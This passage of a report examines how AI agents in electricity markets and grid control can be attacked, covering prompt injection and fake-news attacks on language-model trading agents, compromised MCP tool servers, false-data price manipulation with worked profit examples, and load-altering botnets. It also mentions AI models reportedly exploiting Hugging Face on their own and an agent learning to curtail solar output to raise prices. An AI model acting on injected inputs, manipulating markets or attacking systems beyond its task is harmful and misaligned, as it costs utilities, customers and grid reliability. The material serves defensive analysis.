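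Authority can also spread when one agent gives work to another. Suppose Tarn Valley's planning agent asks a bidding agent to submit tomorrow's offers. If the planning agent passes on its own key, the bidding agent can also curtail parks. A safer system would issue a new credential that allows only offers of up to 60 megawatts, from one park, for one day. The bidding agent could pass on part of that authority but never add to it. This applies Hardy's idea of a capability, in which the right to act comes with the request. The limited credential would stop a hijacked bidding agent from curtailing a park, but not from offering the 60 megawatts at a ruinous price.

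### What each defence misses

A digital signature shows who published a tool and whether anyone has altered it since. Pinning makes the agent use one exact version of the tool, identified by a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. A utility can also pin the tool's description by storing its hash and blocking the description if it changes.

Pinning a tool to one version does not necessarily pin the packages it depends on. Zorz reports that Corelight had pinned one MCP server, but the server ran with 15 different sets of packages in five weeks. The changes affected 23 of its 69 packages, including the one that handled encryption. Corelight reviewed 35 servers and found that the recommended installation methods for 23 of them could cause the same problem.

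Corelight then froze every package on five servers, with a hash for each, and nothing changed over two weeks and 457 launches. The drawback is that frozen code becomes outdated. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already behind the latest versions, including some that were important for security.

| Defence | What it stops | What it fails to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Signed tools | Impostors and tampering by outsiders | A harmful release from the real publisher, or from a thief with the publisher's signing key |
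| Pinned tools and descriptions | Unnoticed changes after approval | Harmful code that reviewers missed, and old flaws that nobody updates |
| Component inventory, a list of every package and model in use | Continued use of parts with known flaws | Flaws and malicious releases that nobody has reported yet |
| Short-lived credentials | Use of a stolen key after it expires | Misuse before then, or by an attacker who controls the agent and can renew the key |
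| A separate, logged identity for each agent | Confusion between agents and staff; staff can also block one agent alone | A harmful action that the agent has permission to take |

The postmark-mcp case shows why a utility needs more than one of these safeguards. Accepting only packages signed by Postmark would have blocked the impostor package from the start. Pinning an early version would have kept out the harmful version, but only until someone approved an update. Bishop Fox, a security testing company, therefore recommends keeping approved tools in an internal registry and reviewing each new version before use.

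Automatic scanning can help with the review but can't replace it. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that looked for instructions, encoded text and unusual length in tool descriptions. It caught 20 of the 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. It missed some attacks written in other languages and some located outside the description.

Manuals and saved notes need similar protection, because signing a tool does not protect the documents it retrieves. Tarn Valley could store a hash of each approved manual and require a person to review changes. The agent's notes change too often for that. Deleting them after a fixed period would be more practical, though a false note could still do harm before it is deleted.

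Hosted tools and models are the hardest to control because the supplier can change the software on its own servers without changing the name or description. Eight of the 18 model names that Shaikh and Montaruli used had no version date, so the same name could later refer to an updated model. A utility can ask for a dated version, but it still relies on the supplier to run that version. If an approved weather service starts returning false forecasts, the signature, the hash and the agent's login can all remain valid.

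## Attacks through energy trading and market systems

A trading agent turns forecasts into binding bids, so a false forecast from an approved weather service can cost a utility money before it affects any equipment. The attacker can also profit by holding a contract whose value depends on the price that results from those bids.

### How a trading agent makes and loses money

A trading agent first forecasts prices and how much power it will have or need. It then submits a bid with a quantity and a price for a particular hour. If the market accepts the bid, the agent has a position, meaning an obligation to deliver or take that power. At settlement, the market operator compares the position with meter readings and charges or pays for the difference, usually at the real-time price.

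In some markets the agent can also keep trading until shortly before delivery. Montel's *Automated intraday trading in power markets* (2026), a vendor's guide, describes software that converts changes in a forecast into trading signals and then trades. Suppose Tarn Valley Electric, the fictional utility, has sold 60 megawatt-hours of solar power for noon tomorrow, and a new forecast lowers the expected output to 45. The agent buys 15 megawatt-hours to cover the gap. If an attacker falsified the forecast, Tarn Valley now owns power it doesn't need and has to sell it back at whatever price it can get.

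A language model can choose the bid itself. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026) describes an agent for auctions in which small producers and consumers trade with each other. The agent's prompt contains its role as buyer or seller, the price limits, the auction type, and its bids and rewards from the last ten rounds. GPT-5 mini then returns a bid and a short explanation. The paper doesn't test any attacks, but someone who altered the record of past rewards could make losing bids look profitable.

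### Locational prices and a two-zone example

The locational marginal price at a node has three parts. The energy part is the same everywhere. The congestion part appears when a line is full and a more expensive local plant has to supply the next unit. The loss part covers power that turns into heat in transmission. If a line loses 2% of the power from a plant that charges $20 per megawatt-hour, each megawatt-hour delivered costs about $0.40 more.

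Jia, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of Data Quality on Real-Time Locational Marginal Price*, leave out losses and write the price at node *i* as

λᵢ = η − Σₖ *A*ₖᵢ μₖ

Here η is the energy part, and the sum runs over the congested lines. *A*ₖᵢ is the change in flow on line *k* when node *i* feeds in one more unit, and μₖ is the amount the system would save if line *k* could carry one more unit.

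Suppose plants in zone A generate at $20 per megawatt-hour, a plant in zone B generates at $60, and the line from A to B can carry 100 megawatts. Demand in B is 90 megawatts. The plants in A can supply all of it without filling the line, so the price is $20 in both zones.

Tarn Valley buys the power for zone B, and an attacker has raised its demand forecast to 120 megawatts, so its agent bids for 120 in the day-ahead market. The line can deliver only 100, so the market schedules B's plant for the other 20, and the price in B rises to $60. In the formula, η is 20, μ is 40, and *A* is −1 because each megawatt fed in at B frees one megawatt on the line. The price is therefore 20 + 40 = 60.

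The attacker profits by holding a financial transmission right, a contract that pays the difference in electricity prices between two places. US markets generally settle these rights on day-ahead prices. If the day-ahead price is $40 per megawatt-hour higher at B than at A, a 50-megawatt right from A to B pays 50 × $40 = $2,000 for each hour.

The real-time market then corrects the error. Demand turns out to be 90 megawatts, the price in B falls back to $20, and Tarn Valley sells its surplus at that price. The table assumes that B's plant can cancel its start at no cost.

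| One hour | True forecast | False forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Tarn Valley's day-ahead purchase | 90 MW at $20 = $1,800 | 120 MW at $60 = $7,200 |
| Surplus sold back in real time | None | 30 MW at $20 = $600 |
| Tarn Valley's net cost | $1,800 | $6,600 |
| Payment to the attacker's 50 MW right | $0 | $2,000 |
| Payment to holders of the other 50 MW | $0 | $2,000 |
| Profit of B's plant, which never runs | $0 | $800 |

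Tarn Valley loses $4,800 an hour, more than twice what the attacker gains. A smaller forecast error would also have worked. A forecast of 101 megawatts would have produced the same $60 price, but a forecast of 99 would have left it at $20.

Jia and colleagues prove that, in their simplified model of real-time locational prices, the possible states of the grid fall into regions, each with its own set of congested lines and its own prices. False data changes prices only if it moves the estimated state into a different region. An attacker therefore does best to wait for a day when a line is close to its capacity.

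### Research on false data in electricity markets

Most of this research concerns falsified meter readings, which affect real-time prices through state estimation. Xie, Mo and Sinopoli (2011) made a first attempt to formalize the economic effect. Using a 14-node test network, they showed that an attacker who knows how the network is wired could evade the bad-data test and profit from virtual bids. A virtual bid is a day-ahead trade that the trader reverses in real time without delivering power.

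*Bad Data Injection Attack and Defense in Electricity Market* (2012) works through a trade of this kind. Because a transmission line is at its limit, the day-ahead price is $20 at one node and $35 at another. The attacker buys 100 megawatts at the first node and sells 100 at the second, gaining $15 per megawatt-hour. At unchanged prices, reversing both trades in real time would lose that $15, but the attacker alters two meter readings by about 8 megawatts each, which moves the estimated flow below the line's limit. The real-time price becomes $30 at both nodes, so reversing the trades costs nothing and the attacker keeps $1,500 an hour. The paper models attack and defense as a game in which the operator chooses which meters to protect and the attacker chooses which to falsify.

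Jia and colleagues tested how far such results extend, using networks of 14 and 118 nodes. False readings had little effect on prices unless the attacker could adapt them to the current state of the grid. Their effect also shrank as the network grew, and a nonlinear estimator weakened attacks designed using a linear model. False breaker positions affected prices much more, especially on the larger network, because they change which lines the software treats as in service. The study's model leaves out the N-1 limits that real markets include in their prices. It also takes the list of congested lines directly from the state estimate, whereas some operators take it from a dispatch calculation run five minutes ahead.

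Anwar and Mahmood (2026), in *Learning-Based Stealthy Load Redistribution Attacks for Market Price Manipulation in Smart Grids*, simulated an attacker who, like the one in Islam and colleagues' study, has no network model. The attacker learns from meter readings how demand at each node affects the flow on each line, then falsifies demand at several nodes without changing the total, keeping each change within a set limit of up to 20%. On a 14-node network, the statistic used to detect bad data was 37.3 during the attack, below the alarm threshold of 56.9 and slightly lower than with ordinary noise and no attack.

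The false readings made a line appear overloaded, and prices that had been equal across the network diverged. All the prices Anwar and Mahmood plot lie between $37.50 and $40.50 per megawatt-hour, though they call the changes significant. At the maximum difference of $3, a 50-megawatt right would earn $150 an hour. Profits could be larger in a real network with a wider gap between cheap and expensive plants, as they are in the two-zone example.

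All these results come from simulations. The attacker must both tamper with SCADA data and have a trading account that profits from the tampering. Falsifying one utility's demand forecast is easier because it requires no SCADA access or network model.

Local energy markets are more exposed because participants report their own data. *Cybersecurity Issues in Local Energy Markets* (2025) considers insiders who misreport data to increase profits or cut bills, and outsiders who intercept messages to or from the market operator. *Quantity-Level FDIA in SDR-Based P2P Energy Trading* (2026) points out that a falsified quantity can change the market's outcome without changing anyone's actual consumption or generation. Physical checks on the feeder would then miss the tampering, so the paper looks for signs of it before the market clears.

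### Attacks on language-model trading agents

The main experiments on language-model trading agents concern shares, cryptocurrencies and simulated product markets, not electricity. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested roughly 10,000 decisions on 15 US shares. For each decision, the agent made a single call to GPT-4o-mini, which received market data and news and returned an instruction to buy, sell or hold. The attacker could only post text to the sources of the agent's news. An attack succeeded if it changed the decision or the quantity.

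Text that tried to override the agent's instructions succeeded 14% of the time, and fabricated market information succeeded 62% of the time. Two fake reports of about 30 words each, one about the arrest of a chief executive, succeeded every time on all 15 shares. Style mattered more than the claim. Removing the named source or the urgent wording from the arrest report cut its success rate from 100% to 0%. Defences against prompt injection help as little against fabricated market information as they do against false telemetry.

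Stronger models were not reliably safer. GPT-5 changed its decision in 45% of tests with five of the strongest attacks, about the same as GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every fake item labeled as adversarial, but 46% of the attacks succeeded when the same items appeared as ordinary headlines.

A changed decision can be reasonable, since a careful human trader might also sell after reading about an arrest. The agent had no tool for checking the report, and several of the models are now old. The financial damage varied, and a campaign of false good news left the victims $1,309 better off on average, on $10,000 of their own money, because the shares happened to rise.

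In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) also attacked the tools that supply an agent's data. They replayed a month of trading in about 100 large US shares. Fake news cut the return from 11.6% to 5.3% for an agent that chose its own steps, and at one point that agent had 77% of its portfolio in a single share. An agent that followed a fixed sequence of steps returned 5.8% under the same attack and never put more than 19% of its portfolio into one share. The fixed sequence appears to have limited the damage, though the agent still relied on fake news for its decisions.

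In another test, a compromised MCP server returned real data until a chosen date, then supplied false prices and matching social media posts. The agent bought during the fake crash and sold everything during the fake recovery. Yan and colleagues also list tampering with an agent's record of its own holdings as an attack. For a battery, this would mean a false charge level.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, reports two more attacks that used news. In one study, altering headlines on a single day with look-alike letters and hidden text reduced annual returns by 3.7 percentage points on average and 17.7 at worst. In the other, 69% of fake news items reached the agent's decision, but only 26.7% changed the trade.

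*Market Signal Injection* (2026) is closer to power markets because it involves a few firms competing on price. One firm edits the market information that a rival's pricing agent receives, without changing the underlying numbers. As Wang and Saxena summarize it, changing number formats, the order of competitors or the commentary was enough to shift the agent's prices. Only a few power plants may be able to serve an area behind a congested line, so their owners could have a similar motive. They would still need a way to edit the data before it reached the rival's agent.

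Adding more agents as checkers gave mixed results. Wang and Saxena found that attacks succeeded 84% of the time against agents that debated each other and 10% of the time against a hierarchical group. They measured each design against its own normal decisions. *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (2026) studies how a planted social media post spreads through such groups, and Wang and Saxena report that arranging the agents well can reduce the post's effect.

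These findings may apply only partly to electricity. Power traders respond to news about failed plants and lines, but an agent can often check such a report against official outage notices. An agent trading shares may have no equally quick way to check a rumour about an executive. Power trading agents are more vulnerable to false forecasts, because nobody can compare a forecast of tomorrow's demand with actual demand until tomorrow.

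### How false prices move real power

Batteries, car chargers and some factories adjust their consumption to prices, so a false price can change power flows without anyone sending a command to the equipment. Suppose demand in zone B is 90 megawatts again, and an attacker alters the price signal that an aggregator receives so that power appears almost free. The aggregator's software starts charging 25 megawatts of batteries. Demand rises to 115 megawatts, the line reaches its limit, and B's plant has to run. The real-time price in B is now $60, and a trader who had bet on a high price profits. An investigator who examined only the market operator's data would find real congestion and no false readings. *Cybersecurity Issues in Local Energy Markets* describes an outside attacker who tampers with price signals in this way.

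A false high price can cause batteries to discharge in the afternoon, leaving them empty for the evening peak.

False forecasts can also affect how many plants run. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* finds that inflated demand forecasts mostly raise costs by starting unnecessary plants. Forecasts that understate peak demand are more dangerous because the operator schedules too few plants and may have to cut off customers.

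The harm from a manipulated price forecast depends on how it changes electricity use, so a larger error isn't necessarily more harmful. Adding $20 to the forecast for every hour would leave a factory's schedule unchanged, because the same hours would still be cheapest. Swapping the forecasts for 3 a.m. and 6 p.m. could move its consumption into the evening peak without changing the day's average forecast price. In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, Kortmann and Cramer (2026) attacked price forecasts used to schedule energy-intensive production. They argue that researchers should design such attacks around the schedule's sensitivity to errors.

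*Opportunities for Price Manipulation by Aggregators in Electricity Markets* (2016) examines how an aggregator can also raise prices without any false data. Suppose one aggregator's solar panels supply 30 megawatts in zone B, leaving 90 for the rest of the system to supply. If the aggregator curtails 12 megawatts, the rest of the system has to supply 102, and the price rises from $20 to $60 per megawatt-hour. The aggregator then earns $1,080 an hour from its remaining 18 megawatts, up from $600. Someone who hijacked Tarn Valley's agent could do the same.

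The spread of flexible demand gives attackers more ways to target energy markets. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) describes price formation as an attack surface and points to data centres that adjust their workloads to prices. *Survey of Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (Maleki, Pan and colleagues, 2024) warns that attackers who control many high-wattage devices can disrupt markets as well as destabilise the grid.

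Flexibility also helps operators absorb an attack. *A Cyber Insurance Policy for Hedging Against Load-Altering Attacks* (2025) simulated an attacker who raised demand on one branch of a local network by 30% at 8 p.m. Operating costs changed only marginally because the operator could curtail other demand and trade in the market. This result does not address how a sudden change in power affects the grid's frequency, which the next section covers.

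### Many agents and one bad feed

Suppose 50 aggregators each control 20 megawatts of batteries and subscribe to the same price forecast. If an attacker altered the forecast so that power at 2 a.m. looked unusually cheap, all of them could charge at once. That would add 1,000 megawatts of demand, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, even though each company stayed within its own 20-megawatt limit.

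Wang and Saxena cite a stock market example of how quickly false news can move prices. In April 2013, hackers posted a false report of explosions at the White House from the Associated Press's Twitter account, and the S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes. In Wang and Saxena's experiments, each successful attack led an agent to trade about $16,000 of its $20,000 buying power in the direction the attacker chose. They multiply this figure by the number of agents reading the same feed, which assumes that all the agents react alike. Real agents use different models and hold different positions, which would weaken the effect.

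In a pilot reported in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Zheng (2026) trained three kinds of trading agent on price data for three cryptocurrencies. Agents that followed the herd produced the most frequent but shortest episodes of market stress, while manipulative agents produced the fewest and longest-lasting. A brief episode could matter more in electricity trading, because the grid has to supply power to any batteries that charge during it.

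Auctions reduce this risk if the agents submit bids with price limits. Suppose all 50 aggregators offer to pay at most $25 for power at 2 a.m. As their combined demand raises the price, the market rejects some bids, and fewer batteries charge. Devices that only respond to a published price have no similar limit on their combined demand. A second forecasting company would also help, unless both companies rely on the same weather model.

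### Bid limits, kill switches and monitoring

A bid limit is the most direct defence against the attack on Tarn Valley. If software outside the agent blocked purchases more than 10% above the recent demand of 90 megawatts, the agent could buy at most 99 megawatts, and the line would not fill. But if demand were 95 megawatts, the same rule would allow 104.5, enough to raise the price.

A price limit would add some protection. If Tarn Valley refused to pay more than $40, B's plant would stay off and the price would stop at $40, so the attacker's right would pay $1,000 instead of $2,000. With either limit, though, Tarn Valley might buy too little in advance for a genuinely hot day and pay a high real-time price for the rest.

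Position limits cap a trader's total exposure across all bids and contracts. A limit of 10 megawatts on transmission rights would reduce the attacker's income to $400 an hour, unless the attacker held rights through several companies. A limit on the total position of the victim's agent prevents many small bids from adding up to a large loss.

A kill switch blocks new orders and cancels open ones, but it cannot undo accepted bids. If staff stopped Tarn Valley's agent after the day-ahead auction, the utility would still own 120 megawatts for the next day. Somebody would have to sell the surplus by hand, so the trading desk needs people who can trade without the agent.

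Market monitors can compare data from many firms, so they might notice that the same trader profited each time the demand forecast for zone B was wrong. This works better against repeated attacks than a single one, and monitors usually find them only after the trader has been paid. *Data-driven detection of financially motivated cyber attacks in the energy market* (Alsharif, 2026) studies how to detect false data that attackers use to move locational prices.

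### Rules for algorithmic trading

The EU revised REMIT, its regulation against abuse in wholesale energy markets, in May 2024. Article 5a now requires companies that use algorithmic trading to notify their national regulator and ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators. They must also have trading limits and controls against erroneous orders, and they must test and monitor their systems. Bird & Bird's *Are you ready for REMIT II?* explains that Article 5a follows the EU's existing rules for financial markets. It also describes a study by the Dutch regulator, which found that algorithms can improve price formation but may increase volatility and manipulation.

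REMIT defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer decides details such as the timing, price or quantity of an order with little or no human involvement. A language-model agent that submits its own bids fits this definition. An agent that only recommends trades may not, depending on how much the human trader decides. ACER's *Revised REMIT brings new obligations for market participants* (2024) announced an open letter with examples of who has to notify regulators. Article 5a should lead companies to set the bid limits described above, but notifying a regulator does not show that an agent can resist a false forecast.

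The US anti-manipulation rule focuses on fraud. Under FERC's *Prohibition of Energy Market Manipulation* (2006), the regulator must show that an entity used a fraudulent scheme, misrepresented or wrongly omitted an important fact, or acted in a way that deceives others. It must also show that the entity did so in connection with a transaction under FERC's jurisdiction and with scienter, the legal term for a guilty state of mind. FERC does not have to show that anyone lost money. Akin Gump's *Federal Court Upholds FERC’s Expansive Use of Anti-Market Manipulation Rule* reports that a court agreed FERC need not necessarily allege harm to bring a claim.

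### Who is liable for a hijacked agent

If an attacker hijacks Tarn Valley's agent and uses it to raise the price in zone B, the attacker has clearly committed fraud under the US rule, which covers indirect conduct. Tarn Valley's liability is less clear. FERC wrote that the rule is not meant to regulate "negligent practices or corporate mismanagement", so a utility that was merely careless should not be guilty of manipulation.

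The law firm Post & Schell (2015) notes, however, that recklessness can satisfy the scienter requirement, though federal appeals courts disagree on how to define it. A utility that had ignored repeated warnings about its agent, or left it running after a similar attack, would have a weaker defence than one that suffered a new kind of attack despite reasonable controls. In the cases cited here, no court has tested this argument on an AI agent.

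Tarn Valley could also break other rules without intending to. A separate FERC regulation requires sellers authorized to charge market rates to give market operators accurate information, with an exception for sellers that exercised due diligence. If a hijacked agent misreported a solar park's available output, the outcome of the case could depend on how well the utility had secured the agent.

REMIT gives the agent's owner less protection. Its main definition of manipulation covers orders that give, or are likely to give, misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and it does not mention intent. A European utility could therefore face a claim over a hijacked agent's bids even if nobody at the company knew about them. It could also face a claim under Article 5a if its controls were inadequate.

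Records of what the agent had seen before each bid would matter in either system. In the GreenHat case, over trading in the PJM market in the eastern United States, FERC inferred intent from circumstantial evidence, according to Mondaq's *FERC Imposes Substantial Penalties and Disgorgement in GreenHat Case*. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found that studies of manipulated inputs generally do not record the inputs to each decision, and identified only one system that logs the path from evidence to trade.

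Whether or not manipulation was found, Tarn Valley would normally have to pay for its accepted bids first and then try to recover the money from the attacker or a supplier. Its contract with the agent's vendor might limit what it could claim.

The law is least clear when there is no attacker. An agent told to maximize revenue could learn to curtail 12 megawatts of solar in zone B because doing so raises the price. It would not have submitted false data or been told to manipulate the market. Evans argues in *Regulating Electricity-Market Manipulation* that FERC's rule covers only manipulation that involves fraud, and that FERC has to stretch the wording to cover other kinds. FERC defines fraud to include any action taken for the purpose of impairing a well-functioning market, but it would still have to identify who had that purpose. If Tarn Valley's staff noticed the pattern and let the agent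 continue, FERC could argue that the purpose was theirs.

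## From a wrong command to an outage, and who could cause one

A hijacked agent can send a harmful command without causing a blackout. If the agent at Tarn Valley, a fictional utility, orders an 80-megawatt solar park to stop producing, the utility loses money and other plants replace the power within seconds. A worse command could damage equipment or cut off a neighbourhood. A system blackout shuts down the whole grid, and operators need days to restart it in stages. How much harm a command does depends mainly on how much power it shifts at once and which lines have to carry the difference.

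### How fast the frequency falls

The generators on a grid turn in step, and their speed sets the frequency of the current, which is 60 hertz (cycles per second) in North America. When a large plant disconnects, the remaining generators have to deliver more power than their turbines are putting in. The extra comes from the energy of their own rotation, so they slow down. The frequency starts to fall at a rate of

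*f*₀ × Δ*P* / (2 × *H* × *S*)

Here *f*₀ is the normal frequency, Δ*P* is the lost power, and *S* is the combined capacity of the running generators. The inertia constant, *H*, is the number of seconds their rotation alone could supply that much power.

Suppose a grid has 60,000 megawatts of generators running, with an inertia constant of 4 seconds, and loses a 1,000-megawatt plant. The rotating machines hold 240,000 megawatt-seconds of energy, and the shortfall uses up 1/240 of it each second. Rotational energy varies with the square of the speed, so the speed falls by half that fraction, or 1/480 each second. On a 60-hertz grid, the frequency therefore falls by 0.125 hertz per second.

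The formula covers only the first moments. Automatic controls on the generators put more power into the turbines within seconds, and slower controls bring in reserves over the next few minutes to restore the frequency. Texas always keeps at least 2,700 megawatts in reserve in case several nuclear units fail together, according to *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019). The paper simulated a real grid with about 82,000 megawatts of demand. When demand suddenly rose by 1%, the frequency fell to 59.875 hertz in about nine seconds and then levelled off. With an inertia constant of 4 seconds and no response from the generators, it would have fallen to about 59.3 hertz in the same nine seconds.

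If the reserves are too small or too slow, relays automatically disconnect blocks of customers, which engineers call load shedding. With the Texas settings that Huang and colleagues used, relays cut 5% of demand when the frequency falls to 59.3 hertz, 15% in total by 58.9 and 25% by 58.3. Hospitals and other critical customers stay connected. Load shedding is meant to stop the frequency from falling before generators disconnect to protect themselves, which they do after two seconds at 58 hertz and immediately at 57.5. Every generator that disconnects makes the shortfall larger, so the grid could then collapse.

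Solar panels and batteries connect through inverters and usually add no inertia. If they replaced enough conventional plants to halve the inertia constant, the same loss would lower the frequency twice as fast, at 0.25 hertz per second. Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) point out in *BlackIoT* that an attacker could use public data on the generation mix to choose an hour when inertia is low.

### Could hijacked appliances black out a grid?

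Soltan and colleagues studied what an attacker could do with a botnet (a large group of hijacked devices) of internet-connected air conditioners, water heaters and similar appliances. The attacker could raise demand by switching them all on at once, without access to SCADA. In a nine-node model of the western US grid, a 30% rise in demand disconnected every generator.

Their most alarming result came from a model of the Polish grid at its summer 2008 peak. A 1% rise in demand overloaded some lines, whose power then shifted to other lines and overloaded those too. The cascade disabled 263 lines and cut off power to 86% of demand. An attacker would have needed to control about 210,000 air conditioners, or one for every 67 households in Poland.

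Huang and colleagues tested similar attacks on their model of a North American grid with more than 5,000 nodes, and none caused a blackout.

| Sudden change in demand | Soltan and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1% rise | Polish grid: 86% of demand loses power | No customer, generator or line disconnects |
| 10% rise | – | Relays shed 5% of demand; no further lines overload |
| 30% rise | Nine-node model: every generator disconnects | Relays shed up to 25% of demand; parts of the grid drift to different frequencies |
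| 30% fall | – | A quarter of generation disconnects; frequency returns close to 60 hertz |

Load shedding explains much of the disagreement. When Huang and colleagues raised demand by 15% in the nine-node model without load shedding, all three generators disconnected. When they included load shedding, relays cut 15% of demand in two steps, and every generator and line stayed in service.

The two studies also treat overloaded lines differently. Soltan and colleagues removed a line as soon as its flow exceeded its rating. Huang and colleagues calculated how long a relay would wait before disconnecting the line:

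*T* = 0.14 × *T*ₚ / ((*I* / *I*ₜₕ)^0.02 − 1)

*I* is the current, *I*ₜₕ is the threshold at which the relay starts timing, and *T*ₚ is a setting that scales the delay. Huang and colleagues set *I*ₜₕ to twice the line's limit and *T*ₚ to 0.05 seconds. The relay then disconnects a line carrying 2.5 times its limit after about 1.6 seconds, and one carrying 2.1 times its limit after about 7 seconds. It never disconnects a line at 1.5 times its limit, which gives operators time to reduce the flow.

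The N-1 rule gives another reason to doubt the Polish result. In Texas, 1% of peak demand is about 700 megawatts, far less than the 2,700 megawatts the grid can lose. Huang and colleagues therefore suspect that the Polish model did not satisfy the N-1 rule even before the attack.

The reply by Huang and colleagues is the better guide to how a well-run grid would respond, because it includes the protections that real grids have. But its conclusions depend on those protections working, and they acknowledge that some past blackouts began when a wrongly configured device failed to operate. Their threshold for line relays is also generous, since a line at 1.5 times its limit heats up and sags, and could touch a tree. They spread the extra demand evenly across the grid and left attacks concentrated in one region for later work.

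An attack that alternated between raising and lowering demand came closer to disconnecting generators. Huang and colleagues simulated a 10% rise in demand followed by a larger fall, and the frequency levelled off at 61.7 hertz. Generators disconnect immediately at 61.8 hertz and, under the same settings, after 30 seconds above 61.6, so the grid had little margin. Repeating the cycle could use up the demand available for shedding, but the attacker would need at least five cycles, and each would also disconnect some of the hijacked devices.

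Operators can also prepare for such attacks. *Protecting the Grid Against MAD Attacks* describes two algorithms that set each power plant's output so that a sudden change in demand would not immediately overload any line. It also gives a way to check in advance whether operators could clear short overloads quickly enough.

### One feeder or a large fleet

An AI agent that controls equipment on one feeder can't change the grid's frequency much. The table applies the formula to the same 60,000-megawatt grid with an inertia constant of 4 seconds. The last column shows how long the frequency would take to reach 59.3 hertz if it kept falling at the initial rate.

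| Command | Sudden change | Initial fall in frequency | Time to reach 59.3 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feeder's batteries stop supplying power | 10 MW | 0.00125 Hz per second | 9 minutes |
| A Tarn Valley solar park shuts down | 80 MW | 0.01 Hz per second | 70 seconds |
| A large battery fleet stops supplying power | 3,000 MW | 0.375 Hz per second | 1.9 seconds |
| The same fleet switches to charging | 6,000 MW | 0.75 Hz per second | 0.9 seconds |

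Customers on the feeder have less protection than the grid as a whole, because most feeders have no parallel route for the power and the N-1 rule does not apply to them. If the agent opened the wrong switch, everyone beyond it would lose power until somebody closed it again. The agent could also push the voltage outside its limits, as in Xia's simulations, and damage appliances without causing an outage. These are the most likely physical harms from an agent with write access, because they require only one bad command and no failure elsewhere.

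A fleet agent could affect the whole grid. Suppose it controls 3,000 megawatts of batteries that are discharging at full power during the evening peak. If an attacker makes them charge at full power instead, the grid loses 3,000 megawatts of supply and gains 3,000 megawatts of demand. This 6,000-megawatt change is 10% of the grid's 60,000-megawatt capacity. In Huang and colleagues' simulation, a change of about that size triggered one round of load shedding, and then the grid stabilized. If demand on this grid were close to its capacity, one round would cut off customers using about 3,000 megawatts, which would be a serious outage but not a blackout.

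The result could be worse if most of the batteries were in one area, because the lines into that area might overload before the frequency fell far. It could be milder if the commands took a minute to reach all the batteries, since reserves would have time to respond. The price-driven charging described earlier would probably also take effect more slowly than a direct command.

A fleet agent would make the attack easier. An attacker would need six million one-kilowatt appliances to change demand by 6,000 megawatts, and Huang and colleagues reasonably treat control of that many devices as a pessimistic assumption. A fleet operator already has that control, so an attacker would need to compromise only the operator's agent or credentials. The remaining defences would be the grid's own protection and any limits the operator places on the agent.

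The same arithmetic helps in judging Forescout's warning that losing 4.5 gigawatts of solar power could lower Europe's frequency from 50 to 49 hertz. If Europe had 300 gigawatts of generators running with an inertia constant of 4 seconds, the frequency would initially fall by 0.09 hertz per second. Even if no reserves responded, it would take more than ten seconds to reach 49 hertz, or about five seconds on a sunny day with half as much inertia. Reaching 49 hertz would therefore require simultaneous control of all 4.5 gigawatts, along with low inertia or a poor response from reserves. Even then, load shedding would come before a blackout.

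### What attackers have done to real grids

The best-known attacks on power grids caused local outages. Huang and colleagues recount that on 23 December 2015, attackers entered the SCADA systems of three regional distribution companies in Ukraine, having used phishing emails to deliver malware called BlackEnergy. They disconnected 30 substations for three hours, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. On 17 December 2016, a second attack using more advanced malware, called Industroyer, cut power to part of Kyiv for over an hour. Both attacks caused outages by disconnecting substations, and neither relied on AI agents or on disturbing the grid's frequency.

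The December 2025 attack in Poland involved smaller and more scattered sites. SecurityBrief reports that, according to the industrial security company Dragos, a group Dragos calls ELECTRUM targeted combined heat and power plants and the systems that manage renewable energy, and deliberately tried to affect equipment. Dragos saw this as an expansion from transmission into the decentralized parts of the grid. An AI agent that dispatches solar parks or batteries would connect to management systems like these.

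A cyberattack can shut down a power plant without causing a wider outage. In August 2026 The Telegraph reported that Iran-backed hackers had broken into a British power plant and prompted a four-day shutdown. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) says the newspaper found no effect on Britain's wider power supply. The type of plant and the devices the hackers reached were still unknown.

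US agencies have tracked a similar threat since at least March 2026. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes a group, believed to be linked to Iran, that attacks industrial controllers in government facilities, water systems and the energy sector. The attackers use the manufacturers' configuration software and don't need to exploit a flaw. In August, US officials warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a device that was central to earlier attacks on water systems. In some towns the attacks changed the water pressure, and officials told residents to boil their water.

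AI gave attackers more direct help in Mexico. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports on a break-in at a water and drainage utility in Monterrey in January 2026. An unidentified attacker used AI tools extensively, including Anthropic's Claude, as part of a wider campaign against Mexican government organizations. The attacker was using AI from outside the utility.

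None of these accounts describes an attack carried out through a utility's own AI agent. That is weak evidence that such attacks are difficult, because few grid agents are publicly known to have write access, so attackers have had few to hijack. A utility might also mistake such an attack for a malfunction.

### The Hugging Face attack

The cyberattack linked to OpenAI's products in the summer of 2026 targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers, and became public in July. Mak (2026), in *Sam Altman pitches utilities on AI grid defense*, groups it with what he calls "autonomous hacks" and reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar exploits by their own models in the following weeks. OpenAI calls the incident "exploiting Hugging Face" and says its Astra model, then unreleased, was not involved.

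The attack was not on a power grid, though the reporting can give that impression because OpenAI was meeting utilities at the time. Those meetings began on 20 July and covered ways to secure the grid, including OpenAI's own cybersecurity services, so OpenAI had a commercial interest in them as well as a safety interest.

The incident still matters to utilities, because an agent with network access may attack other systems without anyone hijacking it.

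### How well AI plans and carries out attacks

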